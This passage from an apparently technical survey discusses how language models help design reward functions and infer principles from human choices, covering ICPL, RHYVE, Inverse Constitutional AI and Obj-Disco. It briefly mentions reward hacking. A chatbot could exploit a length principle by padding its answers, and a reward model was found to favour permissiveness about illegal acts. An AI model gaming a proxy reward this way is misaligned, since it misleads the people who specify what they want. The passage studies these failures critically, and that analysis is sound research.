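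A search can also use far fewer comparisons. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote six reward functions per round for five rounds, and a person picked the best and worst video in each round. Each round takes nine pairwise comparisons, five to find the best and four to find the worst of the rest. Choosing among the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49. On all seven of the harder tasks, ICPL with a simulated judge did better than methods that learn a reward function from scratch, even when those methods had 15,000 comparisons.

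Most of that advantage came from the language model's prior knowledge, not from the 49 comparisons. When the model wrote 30 reward functions without feedback, the best one also beat the other methods on all seven tasks. The table shows how much the feedback added on the five tasks that Yu and colleagues repeated with human judges. Each figure is the task's own score for the best of several runs, and higher is better.

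| Task | No feedback | Simulated judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Five volunteers judged these tasks. The scores with their feedback are higher than those without it on all five tasks, but Yu and colleagues count only three as improvements. The differences for the humanoid and the Allegro hand are tiny compared with the variation between runs.

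Human judgment mattered more when the goal was to make a humanoid jump like a person, a task that had no score. The language model's reward functions usually produced an odd jump in which the humanoid lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round, a volunteer passed over this jump and chose a humanoid that tried to use both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid bent both legs and lowered its upper body before taking off. Seventeen of 20 other volunteers preferred the result to the best jump produced without feedback. A person had also selected the no-feedback jump, so the methods differed in whether those choices were used to write new candidates. But the volunteers compared only one video from each method, so their votes don't show how reliably feedback produces a better jump.

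### No posterior over what the designer wants

These searches can cover a much wider range of objectives than the Bayesian methods, because a program can contain thresholds, exceptions and combinations of features that a weighted sum cannot express. A language model writing reward functions for Alice might penalise red-eye flights in the first batch, before she had thought of them. Written comments extend the range further. If every candidate left out red-eye flights, Alice could point this out in a comment, while her choices alone might never reveal it.

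When a language model writes the candidate rules, the method mainly loses the posterior, which a Bayesian method uses to choose questions, decide when to stop asking and plan cautiously. The language model instead receives the designer's choices as text and writes more candidates as code. This may work like updating a prior learned from the training data, but nobody can inspect that prior or check that the update follows Bayes' rule. The search also has no calculated bound on regret, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes a mistaken choice from a considered one.

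It is also unclear how much the language model learns from the comparison itself. In Bayesian inference, a choice is informative only in relation to the options that the person rejected. When Yu and colleagues left out the rejected reward function and most of the information about how training had gone, results got worse on four of the seven harder tasks and better on three. Runs varied a great deal, but these mixed results suggest that the model may use the chosen reward function largely as an example to build on.

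This flexibility can help when an answer doesn't fit the usual response model. The volunteer chose the grounded humanoid because its movement looked more promising, presumably not because she thought failing to jump was better than jumping. A method that treated her answer as a judgment of which behavior was better would have drawn the wrong conclusion, but the language model's later candidates improved.

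The candidates also depend on what the language model tends to write. Yu and colleagues found that results depended on how varied the first batch was, and they relied on the language model for that variety. If all six candidates share an omission, choosing the best one doesn't correct it. The search also returns its winning reward function for use, so the winner can still turn out worse than one it beat when a stronger agent optimises it.

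### Checking generated rewards before use

Some later systems try to find weak candidates before spending much time on training. Several also work without human judges. The Gran Turismo tournament and ROOT use models to interpret video, and the two systems described here use task scores.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, estimate uncertainty from how often the language model repeats itself. They ask it for many reward functions and split each into components, such as a penalty for falling. A component's uncertainty is

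1 − (share of the samples that contain a nearly identical component).

If 12 of 16 samples include a penalty for falling, that component's uncertainty is 0.25, while a component that appears in only one sample has an uncertainty of 0.94. The system removes redundant candidates before any agent trains on them, then uses a separate numerical method to tune the weights. It spends more effort on uncertain candidates, since an unusual component may be a useful new idea. Yang and colleagues report better reward functions and more efficient searches across 35 tasks.

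This number measures the language model's consistency, not uncertainty about the designer's aims. If all 16 reward functions for Alice penalised price, the price component would have an uncertainty of zero, whatever she thought about price. If none of them mentioned night flights, there would be no night-flight component to mark as uncertain. If a Bayesian method included night flights as a feature, the feature's weight would stay uncertain in the posterior until her answers settled it.

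*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) copies a partly trained agent, trains each copy briefly on a different candidate reward function, and compares the copies by the task's own score. The rankings were unreliable while the agent was still weak. In a task with a robot arm and a cabinet, early tests were unstable or favoured a reward for rough progress, while later tests favoured one closer to the real task.

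Starting with the first reward and then switching to the second worked better than using the second throughout. Over eight runs each, a short warm-up on the first reward raised the average peak success rate from 0.22 to 0.39 and the final rate from 0.02 to 0.16. A warm-up twice as long raised the peak only to 0.23. Results varied widely between runs, and the best schedule depended on the set of candidates, so Wu and colleagues do not recommend one schedule for every task.

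Their finding also matters for human judges. A person who compares videos of weak agents may select the reward function that teaches an agent fastest, even if another fits her aims better. Waiting until the agents are more capable would help, but each question would then require more training, and participants in Yu and colleagues' study already had to wait several hours between rounds. A short training test also can't rule out reward hacking that appears only after longer training.

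### Inferring principles from choices

A language model can also propose rules in plain language to explain choices that people have already made. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses these choices to look for a *constitution*, a short list of principles that a language model follows when it decides which of two answers is better. The paper measures success by *agreement*, the percentage of the original choices that a language model reproduces when it follows the constitution.

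Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair of answers with the person's choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and decides whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or is irrelevant.
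5. The program discards principles that are wrong more often than right or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

A language model can often predict people's ordinary choices without a constitution, which makes its agreement with those choices hard to interpret. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human comparisons of chatbot answers, adding a constitution made little difference to agreement. The researchers therefore also reversed every label, so that the answer people had rejected counted as preferred. GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of the reversed labels on its own and 66% with a constitution inferred from 65 other pairs. With 324 pairs for inference and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%.

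The method had evidently learned something about the reversed preferences, since guessing would score 50%. But reversing GPT-4o's own choices would have scored higher than the constitution in both tests, with 73% in the first and 66% in the second. Agreement also depends on which model applies the principles. With the same constitutions, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels.

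### Do the principles describe the person's aims?

A principle can predict someone's choices without being the reason for them. Suppose an annotator compares 100 pairs of answers and always picks the more accurate one. That answer is the longer one in 80 pairs and the shorter one in 20. A language model can measure length perfectly but recognises the more accurate answer only 75% of the time.

| Principle | Choices it fits if applied perfectly | Choices the language model reproduces |
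|---|---|---|
| Prefer the more accurate answer | 100 | 75 |
| Prefer the longer answer | 80 | 80 |

The method would rank the length principle first, even though she cares only about accuracy. Ranking by agreement favors principles that a language model can apply easily, and these may only be stand-ins for what the person wants. A chatbot trained on the length principle could then exploit it by padding its answers.

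A researcher could correct the mistake by collecting more pairs on which the principles conflict. The length principle gets all 20 of these pairs wrong, while the language model gets about 15 right by trying to judge accuracy. More pairs on which the principles agree would not help, but the researcher could also ask the annotator whether she accepts the length principle.

Real data contain similar patterns. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of choosing the answer in a numbered list. Where it applied, it matched 73% of the choices in AlpacaEval, 62% in Chatbot Arena and 72% in PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from many countries. Few people would say that they aim for numbered lists, but people may like clear answers, which often contain lists. Findeis and colleagues say that their method doesn't show what caused the choices, and that several constitutions may explain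 the same data equally well.

How researchers select data can also create a pattern. To find out why one group in PRISM liked the model Mistral-7b, Findeis and colleagues used 30 comparisons in which members of the group had preferred its answers. The resulting constitutions favoured concise answers. But because Mistral-7b won every comparison, any trait that set its answers apart would have predicted the choices, whether or not people cared about it. Including comparisons that Mistral-7b lost would help test whether the group liked its answers for being concise.

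Another risk is that an irrelevant principle can match a small sample by chance. Findeis and colleagues inferred personal constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users from 9 and 12 choices, and held none back for testing. If 100 irrelevant principles each had an even chance of matching each of nine choices, about two would match at least eight.

### Explaining a reward model

In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) try to explain the scores of a chatbot's reward model as a weighted combination of a few plain-language objectives. Their method, Obj-Disco, compares the chatbot's answers at successive stages of its training on the reward model. It finds the prompts where its current explanation fits the scores worst, has a language model describe how the answers changed, and selects the description that most improves the fit as a candidate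 objective. It then checks that other language models score the candidate consistently and that the chatbot's score on it follows a steady trend during training.

To measure success, Chen and colleagues train a second chatbot on the objectives they found. They divide the score it earns from the original reward model by the score of a chatbot trained directly on that reward model. With Obj-Disco, this ratio exceeded 90% in all their settings. This test is more demanding than checking agreement on a fixed set of pairs, because it shows what happens when a chatbot optimises the inferred objectives.

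The percentage is less informative when the reward model comes from comparisons, because its zero point is then arbitrary. Suppose the reward is 8 before training, 10 after training on the original reward model and 9 after training on the inferred objectives. The ratio of 9 to 10 is 90%, but if we subtract 8 from every score, it becomes 50%.

Obj-Disco can reveal objectives that nobody intended. Chen and colleagues applied it to an openly available reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In one trial, the objectives it found included clearer practical advice, longer answers and more permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. A language model judged that Obj-Disco had found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials, compared with 44.1% for a hand-picked list of 15 objectives and 20.6% for the best other method that proposed its own objectives. A single trial would therefore miss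 the problem about 40% of the time. The objectives found describe the reward model, but not necessarily the people whose choices it was trained on. Those people may have favoured permissive answers, or the reward model may have generalised badly from choices about something else.

People found the objectives hard to recognise. Participants who saw answers chosen to illustrate an objective picked its description from four options correctly 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% when the answers were chosen at random. In another study, participants saw an answer from the original chatbot and chose the most similar of four others. They picked the answer from the chatbot trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the next best method and 20.6% for the untrained chatbot.

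That second study comes close to comparing whole rubrics by the behaviour they induce, but its participants judged similarity to an existing chatbot rather than which behaviour they wanted. Findeis and colleagues scored their constitutions by agreement, and participants in the moral-graph study compared single values. Like Alice, a designer choosing between two whole constitutions could judge them by their text, behaviour or verdicts. The annotator who wants accuracy would probably reject "prefer the longer answer" on reading it, even though it gives the right verdict on 80 of her 100 pairs.
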